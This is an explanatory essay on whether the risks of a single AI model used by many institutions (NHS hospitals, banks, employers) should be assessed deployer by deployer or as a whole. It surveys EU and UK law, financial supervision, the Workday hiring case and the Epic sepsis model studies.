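# Assessing the risks of one AI model used by many institutions: deployer by deployer or as a whole

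## One model, many institutions: the question and the terms

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write, summarise and answer questions. Hundreds of institutions can use the same model at once. For example, a hospital might use it to draft discharge letters, which tell patients and their family doctors what happened during the stay. A regional office might use it to sort referrals into urgent and routine, and an ambulance service could use it to answer staff questions about leave and pay. Each institution can check whether the model does its job there well enough. Are these three checks enough to assess the model's risks, or does somebody also have to look at all three uses together?

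The trio is invented, but the National Health Service (NHS) in England resembles it. In spring 2026 a tool for drafting discharge letters was live at two London trusts, the public bodies that run NHS hospitals and clinics. According to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*, an account of a demonstration of the tool, commercial models including Claude and ChatGPT write parts of each letter and a clinician reviews the result. Digital Health's *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026) reports that there was a plan to take the tool nationwide and that two doctors' organisations wanted more evidence of its safety first. In June 2026 NHS England announced, in *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*, that 505,000 clinicians and support staff would get Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant. Potter (2026), in *NHS Deploys Microsoft AI to Cut Administrative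 Burden*, adds that NHS England will build some agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) centrally, while individual trusts build their own for helpdesk queries, complaints or financial analysis.

### Providers, deployers and what they share

A *provider* builds a model or platform and supplies it to others, as Anthropic does with Claude, OpenAI with ChatGPT and Microsoft with Copilot. A *deployer* is an institution that uses the model in its own work, such as a hospital, a bank or a public agency. Sometimes a *platform operator* between the two runs a common platform for many deployers. NHS England does this with the Federated Data Platform, on which the discharge tool runs. The roles can overlap. NHS England is also the discharge tool's manufacturer under medical device rules, which makes it both a supplier to the trusts and a customer of the AI companies.

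A *shared component* is anything that several deployments have in common, such as a base model, a cloud region (a group of data centres serving one area), a software update or a training dataset. Two hospitals with models from rival companies may still depend on the same cloud region. Researchers use *monoculture*, a term for growing a single crop, to describe many decision-makers relying on one model or on models that behave alike. *Concentration risk* is the broader risk that arises when many institutions depend on few suppliers.

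A *deployment-level assessment* covers one deployer's own use of the model. A *system-level assessment*, also called an aggregate assessment, covers all the deployments together, including what happens when they fail at once. Here "system" means the whole set of deployments. Engineers and lawyers often use the word for a single piece of software, so a hospital can truthfully report that it has assessed "the AI system" after testing one program on its own wards. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, note similar confusion over the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act requires large platforms to assess systemic risks, and scholars still disagree about which system the term refers to.

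### Local, common-cause and cumulative risk

Suppose a hospital treats many elderly patients who each have several chronic illnesses, but the model learned mostly from simpler cases. The letters the model drafts then leave things out. This is a *local* risk because it comes from using this model with these patients, and a nearby hospital using the same model may never face it.

Staff habits are another local source of problems. In the minutes of NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), a member of the Office of the National Data Guardian, a watchdog for health data, worried that clinicians might scrutinise the drafts less as they got used to the discharge tool. The programme team called this a known risk and planned to audit samples over time, and to add controls where review times or editing behaviour looked unsafe. All of these signals are in a trust's own records,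 so a trust has a fair chance of finding the problem if it looks.

Suppose the provider ships an update overnight, and the new version omits any test results that were still pending at discharge. Every hospital using that version has the fault the next morning. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault in a shared component produces failures in many places. It is the simplest kind of *correlated failure*, meaning failures at different deployers that coincide more often than they would if they were independent. An attentive hospital would notice its own discharge letters getting worse, but it couldn't tell from its records that two hundred other hospitals had the same problem, so it might well blame a new intake of junior doctors.

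*Cumulative* risk builds up for one person across several institutions. For example, when a patient describes her symptoms in an unusual way, the hospital's letter may understate her condition, the referral office may rank her as routine, and a benefits agency using the same model may score her claim as weak. Each institution's files hold one unremarkable decision. *Systemic exclusion* occurs when every institution a person turns to refuses or misjudges them. No deployer can detect this from its own records, however good they are, because the other decisions are recorded elsewhere.

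*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures the share of job applicants whom no firm interviews. If each firm interviews a quarter of the applicants and the firms' preferences are random, that share is 75% with one firm, about 24% with five and under 6% with ten, because each added firm interviews a quarter of those the others left out. If all the firms ranked applicants identically, the share would stay at 75% however many firms there were, because the same people would get all the interviews.

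In the paper's simulations with real language models, exclusion was far higher when every firm used the same model than when firms picked models at random. It was somewhat higher when firms shared only a supplier or all used the latest models. The measure does not account for whether applicants suited the job, and it is not obviously unjust for every firm to reject a hopeless application.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that a shared model makes exclusion worse, and they warn against concluding that monoculture is bad from a quick analogy with farming. Raghavan himself had put the worry about monoculture into mathematical form in a 2021 paper with Jon Kleinberg. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still, through correlated failures, leave society worse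 off than noisier independent judges would. The same summary covers work on why a second model might help. Many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about particular people, so someone whom one model gets wrong may do better with another.

Cumulative risk is therefore contested, and the hiring figures come from simulated firms. The dispute over exclusion does not apply to the faulty update, which would be a problem even if no one encountered the model more than once.

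### What can be added up

Some aggregate risks can be assessed by addition. If one hospital expects three harmful letters a year and another expects five, together they expect eight. This holds whether or not they use the same model, because the expected total does not depend on which failures happen at the same time. A health ministry could collect such estimates from every trust and add them up.

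The chance that many deployers fail at once can't be worked out by assessing each deployer separately. Suppose two neighbouring hospitals each lose their drafting tool for one day a year. If the causes are unrelated, the two days will almost never coincide, and either hospital could borrow staff from the other. If both outages come from the same cloud region, they fall on the same day every time. In both cases, each hospital's log shows one day of outage a year. Neither log shows how the two failures are related, and assessing each hospital more carefully on its own would not reveal it.

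Adding up the institutions' separate estimates of harm can understate the total. If each hospital assumes its neighbours are working when it estimates its own harm, the sum will be too low, because in a shared outage there is nowhere to send the patients. Likewise, a person wrongly refused by three institutions is probably worse off than three people wrongly refused once each. Hacker and colleagues include collective harm that exceeds the sum of the individual harms among their four criteria for systemic risk. The others are the scale of the damage, whether it is irreversible, and whether the connections between parts let a failure spread in ways that are hard to predict.

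### Systematic and systemic

*Systematic* risk is often confused with *systemic* risk. *Systematic* risk is an investor's term. Open Risk Manual's *Systemic versus Systematic Risk* gives the standard account, in which diversification removes the risks peculiar to each holding and leaves the systematic ones. Someone who holds shares in many companies loses little when one of them has bad luck, but is still exposed to a recession that hits them all. A model that misreads a certain drug abbreviation poses a systematic risk in this sense, because it makes the same error in every hospital, and adding more hospitals does not average the error away. The *risk floor* is the part of combined risk that remains however many deployments there are, because their failures are correlated.

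*Systemic* risk is a threat to the system as a whole. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea to the study of banking crises and to a much-cited definition by Kaufman and Scott, which contrasts "breakdowns in an entire system" with breakdowns in its parts. A failure shared by many institutions may or may not be systemic. The misread abbreviation could harm patients in every trust and still leave the health service running more or less normally. A failure can also begin in one place and become systemic by spreading. If the referral office stops, its queue can back up into the hospitals, and clinics across the region may have to cancel appointments, even though nobody else's software has a fault.

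The EU's AI Act adds a legal meaning of "systemic risk". It ties the term to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the term describes the model more than the institutions that use it. Hacker and colleagues think this is a mistake. They argue that research on finance has long placed systemic risk in the interactions between parts, and that an older or smaller model can also pose it if enough depends on that model. They list four levels at which AI could create systemic risk. The "single-model" level fits the trio best, where one model underlies hundreds of applications and its errors appear in all of them.

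### Single points of failure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, uses "systemic risks" in yet another sense, for the results of widespread deployment across society and the economy. Its chapter on systemic risks covers jobs and human autonomy. The report discusses shared models later, among the difficulties of managing risk.

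A small number of models, mostly from the US and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields. This reliance creates single points of failure, because a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, and one vulnerability can cause harm in several sectors at once. Buying from different companies may help less than a buyer would hope, because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and so may share weaknesses.

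According to the review, developers, regulators and policymakers struggle to keep track of everything one model supports because it is used in so many sectors. This makes comprehensive testing before release very difficult, and fixing a problem after release disrupts the work of the institutions that rely on the model. Wider adoption since the review's previous edition, in January 2025, has added more places where things can go wrong.

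The passage is a synthesis of other people's research. It makes a good case that the mechanism exists, but it gives no estimate of how often a shared fault spreads or how much damage it does, and the size of the risk is still unknown.

### The case for each level of assessment

People who would leave assessment to the deployer point out that the same error does very different damage in different places. An invented sentence in an answer about annual leave wastes somebody's afternoon, while one in a discharge letter could put a patient back in hospital. The deployer is best placed to know who reads the output, who checks it and what happens next.

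Bengio and colleagues also supply good evidence for assessing risk deployer by deployer. They hold that understanding a system's risk in practice requires examining real deployments, and they cite a study of models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on benchmarks (standardised tests) stayed close to those of more reliable models. In a second study, models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real medical interactions. A central assessor with only benchmark scores could easily have missed both problems.

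Some also object to extra layers of assessment on practical grounds. Hacker and colleagues report that critics of EU law worry overlapping regimes will produce duplicate or conflicting risk assessments, and possibly stifle innovation.

The opposing case is that the whole system can still be exposed even when every institution works carefully. Financial regulators know this argument well, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) applies it to AI. The Bank accepts that controls inside each firm help. But if a widely used model has a weakness, many lenders could misjudge the same risks and misprice credit together, even though each might have managed its own risks well by ordinary standards. Some households or businesses could also lose access to a service. The Bank adds that firms may not solve this by themselves because they can lack the information or the incentive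 to consider the whole system. Reliance on a few suppliers makes the problem worse, especially if firms cannot switch quickly.

These are scenarios, hedged with "could" in nearly every sentence, and finance has features that hospitals lack. When one fund sells in a panic, it pushes down prices for all the others, and discharge letters have no close equivalent. The point about information applies to hospitals too, because a hospital cannot assess a pattern that exists only across other hospitals' records.

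The two positions are mostly about different quantities. Context determines how bad a given failure is, and shared components determine which failures happen together. Their proponents disagree about how much effort the second problem deserves. A system-level assessment would take a lot of effort and add little if shared faults are rare and mild compared with local ones. But if shared faults cause the most harmful incidents, local assessments will miss those incidents, even taken together.

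It is also unclear who could do the system-level work. The provider knows the model but knows little about how it is used, and a platform operator sees only what happens on its own platform. In the NHS, the discharge tool runs on the Federated Data Platform, while Copilot comes through a separate agreement with Microsoft. A trust could not tell from its own patient records or error logs whether the two depend on the same model.

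## Which assessments the law asks for, and from whom

Several laws already require parts of this work. The EU's AI Act puts duties on deployers and providers, data protection law has a rule for common platforms, and financial law requires supervisors to look at all the firms together. Legislators wrote these rules years apart and for different purposes, so they aren't well coordinated. England is outside the EU, so the AI Act doesn't require any assessments from NHS trusts. To see how the Act would apply to the hospital, the referral office and the ambulance service, we can imagine them in Ireland.

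### What a deployer must assess

The main duty on deployers is the *fundamental rights impact assessment* in Article 27, in which an institution sets out, before it first uses an AI system, whom the system could harm and how. The duty covers only systems that count as *high-risk* because of their intended use. Annex III to the Act lists those uses, including hiring, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the European Commission's online text, the duty falls on public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt.

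The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long it will use it and how often. It names the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they could suffer, using information from the provider. It also explains how staff will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if those harms occur, including who is responsible and how people can complain. The results go to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale.

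A deployer can answer all of these questions from what it knows about its own staff and public, and can do so better than any outsider could. But none of the questions is about other deployers, so a benefits agency could complete the assessment honestly without finding out that every hospital in the county used the same model.

Coverage would also be patchy for the three imaginary Irish institutions that share a model, since perhaps only one would have to write an assessment. The ambulance service's assistant for questions about leave and pay is not an Annex III use. The discharge tool, if it is high-risk at all, is high-risk as a medical device under Article 6(1), a category that Article 27 leaves out. The referral office's use is arguable, because Annex III covers emergency triage and eligibility for healthcare, and ranking routine referrals falls somewhere between the two.

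A deployer's duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights applies to the first use of a system. In "similar cases" the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one that the provider carried out, but it must update the assessment when any of the contents go out of date. The Act does not define "similar", and the wording does not obviously confine a deployer to its own earlier work. Reuse is sensible up to a point, since two hundred hospitals would gain little by each writing the same document. But if they all rely on one provider's assessment and it misses a group of patients, every hospital's assessment will miss that group.

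The duty does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment also lets a deployer cross-refer to its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) where the two overlap, and it requires the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to produce a questionnaire for deployers. A common questionnaire would make answers much easier to compare across institutions, but nobody is responsible for comparing them.

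Many shared systems will remain exempt from the high-risk rules for a while after December 2027. The rules will apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the amendment's recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law), the exemption covers a type and model of system rather than individual copies. So if a vendor sells a credit scorer to one bank in November 2027, banks that buy the unchanged product in 2029 also appear to be exempt, which is a large gap when a product has hundreds of users. It is also unclear how much a design must change before the rules apply. Replacing the underlying language model looks like a significant change, but a routine overnight update may not be one.

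Some deployers will become providers. If a benefits agency uses a general office assistant to score claims, the agency has given the product a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties for it. Under the European Union's amendment, the original provider must then share its documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Most vendors will probably include that restriction in their terms.

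The Act requires public authorities to register their use of Annex III systems in an EU database, along with a summary of their fundamental rights assessment. With some effort, a researcher could use the database to count the public bodies that use a given product. But the entries are for products, so two products built on the same model would look unrelated, and private deployers do not have to register their use.

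### What a provider must assess

A *general-purpose* model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Providers of such models have lighter documentation duties, but Article 55 adds more duties if the model carries "systemic risk". The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the July 2026 amendment did not postpone them.

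On paper, this is the assessment that deployers can't do, because it makes one provider responsible for assessing one model's risks across the whole EU. Its scope in practice depends on what counts as systemic risk.

Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk", and Hacker and colleagues break the definition into three parts. First, the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society. Second, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it. Third, it must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The faulty update that leaves pending test results out of discharge letters would easily meet the second part of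 the definition but is harder to fit under the third.

To decide which models have high-impact capabilities, Article 51 relies on a presumption about size. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learned from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 9 × 10^24, just under the line. With 20 trillion tokens it comes to 1.2 × 10^25, just over. The number of institutions that use the model does not enter the calculation.

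The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, specifies four systemic risks that providers should look for: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, offensive hacking, and harmful manipulation. The code's appendix lists discrimination and *hallucinations* (confident false statements) among the things a provider should consider, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this indirect route will get them much attention in practice. They also write that companies that follow the code are legally presumed to comply with the Act. According to the recitals to the European Union's amendment, however, the codes have "limited legal effect" and give no such presumption, although a provider can still rely on an adequate code to show what it has done.

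### Capability or reach

Hacker and colleagues object to the word "specific" in this definition, which they consider reading in three ways. If it referred to broad categories of risk, such as disinformation, almost no risk would count as systemic, because older models pose those risks too. Almost every risk would count if the word covered any risk from a capability that advanced models happen to have, such as writing text. They reluctantly settle on a third reading, in which a risk is systemic only if it is markedly greater in the most advanced models than in lesser ones.

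Newer models generally hallucinate less, so on this reading hallucination is not a risk specific to them and may fall outside the definition. This is an odd result, because far more people depend on the newer models' answers. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow way around it, which is to argue that a better model's rarer mistakes are more convincing and therefore more dangerous.

Their own framework starts from the damage and how it spreads. Besides the single-model level, which fits the trio, they describe three other levels at which AI can create systemic risk:

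- At the *multi-model* level, different models fail together, for instance because they learned from similar data.
- At the *model-platform* level, AI sits inside a large online platform that amplifies its output. They have social media and search engines in mind, which are a different sort of platform from the NHS's.
- At the *model-institution* level, AI becomes part of how a government, police force or bank makes decisions, and old biases settle into the institution's routines.

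The faulty update rates high on the four criteria used to judge whether a risk is systemic. The scale is large because every hospital on that version has the fault. Some of the harm is irreversible, since a patient may learn of a cancer too late. If all the hospitals have to recall patients in the same week and run out of appointments, the collective harm exceeds the sum of the individual cases. The effects also spread through connections that nobody has fully mapped, such as from a letter to the family doctor and then to the pharmacy. All of this could happen with a model that is nowhere near the frontier, whose provider would have no duty under the AI Act to assess systemic risk.

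There are good practical reasons for a compute threshold. Companies need a clear line to know what the law requires of them. It may also be reasonable to spare small companies and to focus limited enforcement on the most likely sources of trouble. A provider also knows a model's total training compute before release, whereas nobody knows how widely hospitals will adopt a model until they have done so. Hacker and colleagues accept thresholds for reasons like these, but they object that the Act writes the threshold into the definition of systemic risk, so that a harmful but unremarkable model seems to pose no such risk.

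The Act also takes some account of reach. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the top models. Reach is one of the criteria listed in Annex XIII, which presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Hacker and colleagues respond that the annex still depends on a definition about the most advanced models. They prefer the approach of the Digital Services Act, which bases its threshold for online platforms on reach alone and sets it at 45 million monthly users in the EU.

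They are probably right about the definition, but it may not matter much for institutions like the trio, which tend to use the large commercial models that the compute presumption was written to cover. The risks the provider looks for matter more. A provider usually wouldn't know that four hundred hospitals were all using its model to summarise patients' notes. It could follow the code diligently and spend months testing whether the model can help to build a weapon, but give very little thought to what happens when so many hospitals use the same model.

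Supervision is also split. Under the European Union's amendment, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, products that the model developer's company group builds on them. National authorities supervise other companies' products and most deployers. So when a hospital supplier builds a drafting tool on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool.

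### One assessment for a common platform

Data protection law allows assessments to be combined more freely. Under Article 35(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The same paragraph allows a single assessment to cover a set of similar operations that present similar high risks. The UK kept this rule when it left the EU, so it applies to NHS trusts.

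Under Recital 92, a broader assessment may be reasonable and economical, for example when public bodies want to set up a common application or processing platform, or when several controllers plan to introduce a common application across an industry. This description closely fits the Federated Data Platform, although recitals only guide how a law is read and are not binding.

In guidelines from 2017, Europe's data protection regulators said, for example, that several town councils installing similar cameras could share one assessment, and that a railway company could write one for the cameras in all its stations. A manufacturer can also assess its own product and pass the result to its customers, but each customer still has to assess its own use.

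The rule lets institutions pool their assessments only if they use the model in "similar" ways. Two hundred trusts that draft discharge letters with the same tool, from the same sort of records, could do so. A hospital that drafts letters, an office that ranks referrals and an ambulance service that answers payroll questions could not, even if they all use the same model.

A pooled assessment also differs from a system-level one. Its writers will often know more about the software than any single trust does, and they have the resources to do one assessment properly. But they can satisfy Article 35 by describing what happens to a patient's data at a typical trust and applying that description to all two hundred. Article 35(1) does not require them to consider what happens if all two hundred trusts go wrong at the same time.

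### How financial supervisors combine the firms

Finance has gone furthest towards an aggregate assessment. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, divides assessment into two tiers.

Firms carry out the lower tier of assessments. Before a bank or insurer signs a contract for technology that supports a critical function, it has to consider its own concentration risk. This means checking whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on the same supplier or on closely connected ones. It has to look at subcontractors too. Each firm then keeps a register of its technology contracts and files it with its supervisor.

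The three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets are responsible for the upper tier. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they first collected the data from the firms' registers and then assessed how critical each supplier was. DORA's criteria cover how a supplier's failure would affect the whole sector, how important the firms that rely on it are, how far they rely on it for critical functions, and how easily they could switch. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) explains that the authorities can supervise the designated companies directly.

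Suppose fifty banks buy fraud-detection software from ten vendors, and all ten vendors run on the same cloud. No bank shares a vendor with more than four others, so each could reasonably conclude that the sector is well spread across suppliers. But each bank's register lists the cloud as a subcontractor, and anyone who combines the fifty registers will quickly find that the banks share it.

The first list, published on 18 November 2025, had nineteen companies. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* says they include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral, was on the list.

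The list has other gaps. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025), argues that some companies missing from the list could have met the criteria, and points to global outages, including one on the day the list was published. It suggests that supervisors might reach the designated companies' own suppliers through those companies' contracts.

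### The UK regime

Britain has a similar regime with a different origin, which HM Treasury (2024) traces to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. The committee had monitored dependence on cloud companies since 2018, and in 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers more directly. A 2023 law then let the Treasury designate a supplier as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee the designated companies. Each company must test how its critical services would cope with severe disruption and send the regulators a self-assessment every year.

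The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the European or British arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*), bringing the total to nine. The law sets no maximum, but the government expects the number to stay small.

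As in the EU, the firms keep their own duties. International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services* reports that banks and insurers remain responsible for due diligence, risk management and contingency plans, while the regulators work with the designated companies on risks to the whole system. UK and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing these companies, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

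Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are on both lists, all build AI models, as does IBM, which is on the EU's list. But the authorities picked them for their place in the sector's computing infrastructure, and Wraight notes that UK oversight applies only to a company's specific systemic services. Designating Google Cloud does not necessarily put Google's Gemini models under supervision. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine.

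In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, and that regulators run AI-specific stress tests (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence for possible designations (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). By late November it had designated the cloud companies but no specialist AI developer.

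UK financial firms already depend on third-party AI. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found it in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, roughly the ones that matter most to a firm. That figure measures how often firms buy AI from outside, but not how many of them buy the same model.

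Starting with the clouds is defensible because many firms reach a language model through one of the big cloud companies. A more resilient cloud makes it less likely that they all lose the model on the same day. But it does very little about a model that works without interruption but misjudges the same borrowers at every bank, which was half of the Bank of England's worry about shared models. The concentration rules deal mainly with suppliers that stop working. To find errors that a working model repeats across firms, supervisors would need samples of its output.

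### A vendor's tool before a court

The American case *Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that Workday sells and many employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's system and every employer turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

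Workday argued that it only supplies software and that its customers do the hiring. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, let the main claims go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to applicants aged forty and over whom Workday's tools had declined to recommend since September 2020. Workday objected that employers use its tools in different ways, but the judge held that all the applicants shared the question of whether the recommendation system itself disadvantaged older people. The potential group is huge, because Workday cited 1.1 billion rejected applications over the period in its own filings.

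Courts apply a lenient standard to provisional orders of this kind, and Workday can ask the court to break up the group after the evidence has been gathered. The order did not decide whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

Still, unlike any of the assessments above, the case examines what one vendor's tool did to the same people across many institutions. That is close to the question of systemic exclusion, and a court can order the vendor to hand over the records needed to answer it. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and it requires someone to notice a pattern in a hundred separate rejections, when most rejected applicants don't know which software screened their application.

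| Rule | Who assesses | Unit assessed | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 (from 2 December 2027) | Public bodies, private providers of public services, users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | One deployer's use of one high-risk system | Other deployers, and uses outside Annex III |
| AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | One model across the EU | Widely used models that are not among the most advanced; everyday errors get little attention |
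| GDPR, Article 35(1) and recital 92 | One controller, or several together | One processing operation, or a set of similar ones | Different uses of the same model, and failures at the same moment |
| DORA, lower tier | Each financial firm | The firm's own technology contracts | Other firms' dependence on the same supplier |
| DORA, upper tier | The three European supervisory authorities | Suppliers across EU finance | Other sectors, and shared errors in a model's output |
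| UK critical third parties regime | The Treasury designates; the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee | Specific services of nine suppliers | Specialist AI developers so far, and other sectors |
| US discrimination law, as in *Mobley v. Workday* | A federal court, on the applicants' evidence | One vendor's tool across many employers | Harm that nobody notices or sues over |

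## What only the deploying institution can find out

Most of these laws start with the institution and its own use of a model, and good evidence supports this approach. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for detecting sepsis (a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs). Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

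The tool is far simpler than a language model. Its first version is a fixed formula that weighs facts from a patient's record and produces a score from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes. Staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen. Every customer had the same formula, so any differences in results between hospitals had to come from the hospitals or from how researchers measured the results.

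### The test at Michigan

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that they reviewed about 38,500 hospitalisations at their own institution between December 2018 and October 2019, and that sepsis had occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

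The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well a model separates patients with a condition from those without it. It is the probability that a patient with the condition gets a higher score than a patient without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

At the alert threshold Michigan used, the model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis (its *sensitivity*) and raised no alert for 83% of those without it (its *specificity*). It raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, or about 7,000, and only 12% of these, about 840, involved sepsis. It missed about 1,700 other sepsis cases.

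Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before going live. It also said the threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, while a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. This doesn't vindicate the model, because the AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two thirds already missed. But Epic was right that a hospital's own choices partly determine how often the tool is wrong, which is a good reason to make hospitals check.

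In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, but a tool that recognises sepsis no earlier than the clinician does is not much help.

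### Why one formula made different errors

Two years later, Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions.

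Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital. The AUROC was 0.72 at a hospital where 4.0% of patients had sepsis and 0.54 at one where 12.0% did. But it did not consistently fall as the sepsis rate rose. It was 0.70 at a hospital with a rate of 8.2% and 0.60 at one with a rate of 6.5%. Nobody could have predicted how well the model would work at a hospital from its sepsis rate alone.

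HealthITAnalytics reported that in a later study, the first version's accuracy fell to around 53% when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflect a clinician's own suspicion of sepsis. If so, the tool's usefulness depends on how quickly a hospital's doctors order tests and how soon the orders reach the record.

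Even a single institution can get different answers. Patel and colleagues list two University of Michigan studies that used the same alert threshold and found nearly the same AUROC, 0.63 and 0.62. But 12% of alerts were right in the first study and 8% in the second. The sepsis rates also differed, at 6.6% and 4.9%, partly because the studies defined sepsis differently.

The effect of the disease rate is easy to work out. Suppose two hospitals each treat 10,000 patients a year and use the same tool, which has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% at both. At a big referral hospital 10% of patients develop sepsis, and at a small-town hospital 2% do.

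| | Referral hospital | Small-town hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cases caught | 600 | 120 |
| Cases missed | 400 | 80 |
| False alarms | 900 | 980 |
| All alerts | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 60% | 89% |

The general formula is

*share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × rate) / (sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate))*

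where the rate is the proportion of patients who have the disease. A nurse at the referral hospital who answers five alerts will find two cases of sepsis. At the small-town hospital it takes about nine alerts to find one, and after a few weeks of that she may well stop hurrying.

### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which a hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It outperformed the old version at all four, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported.

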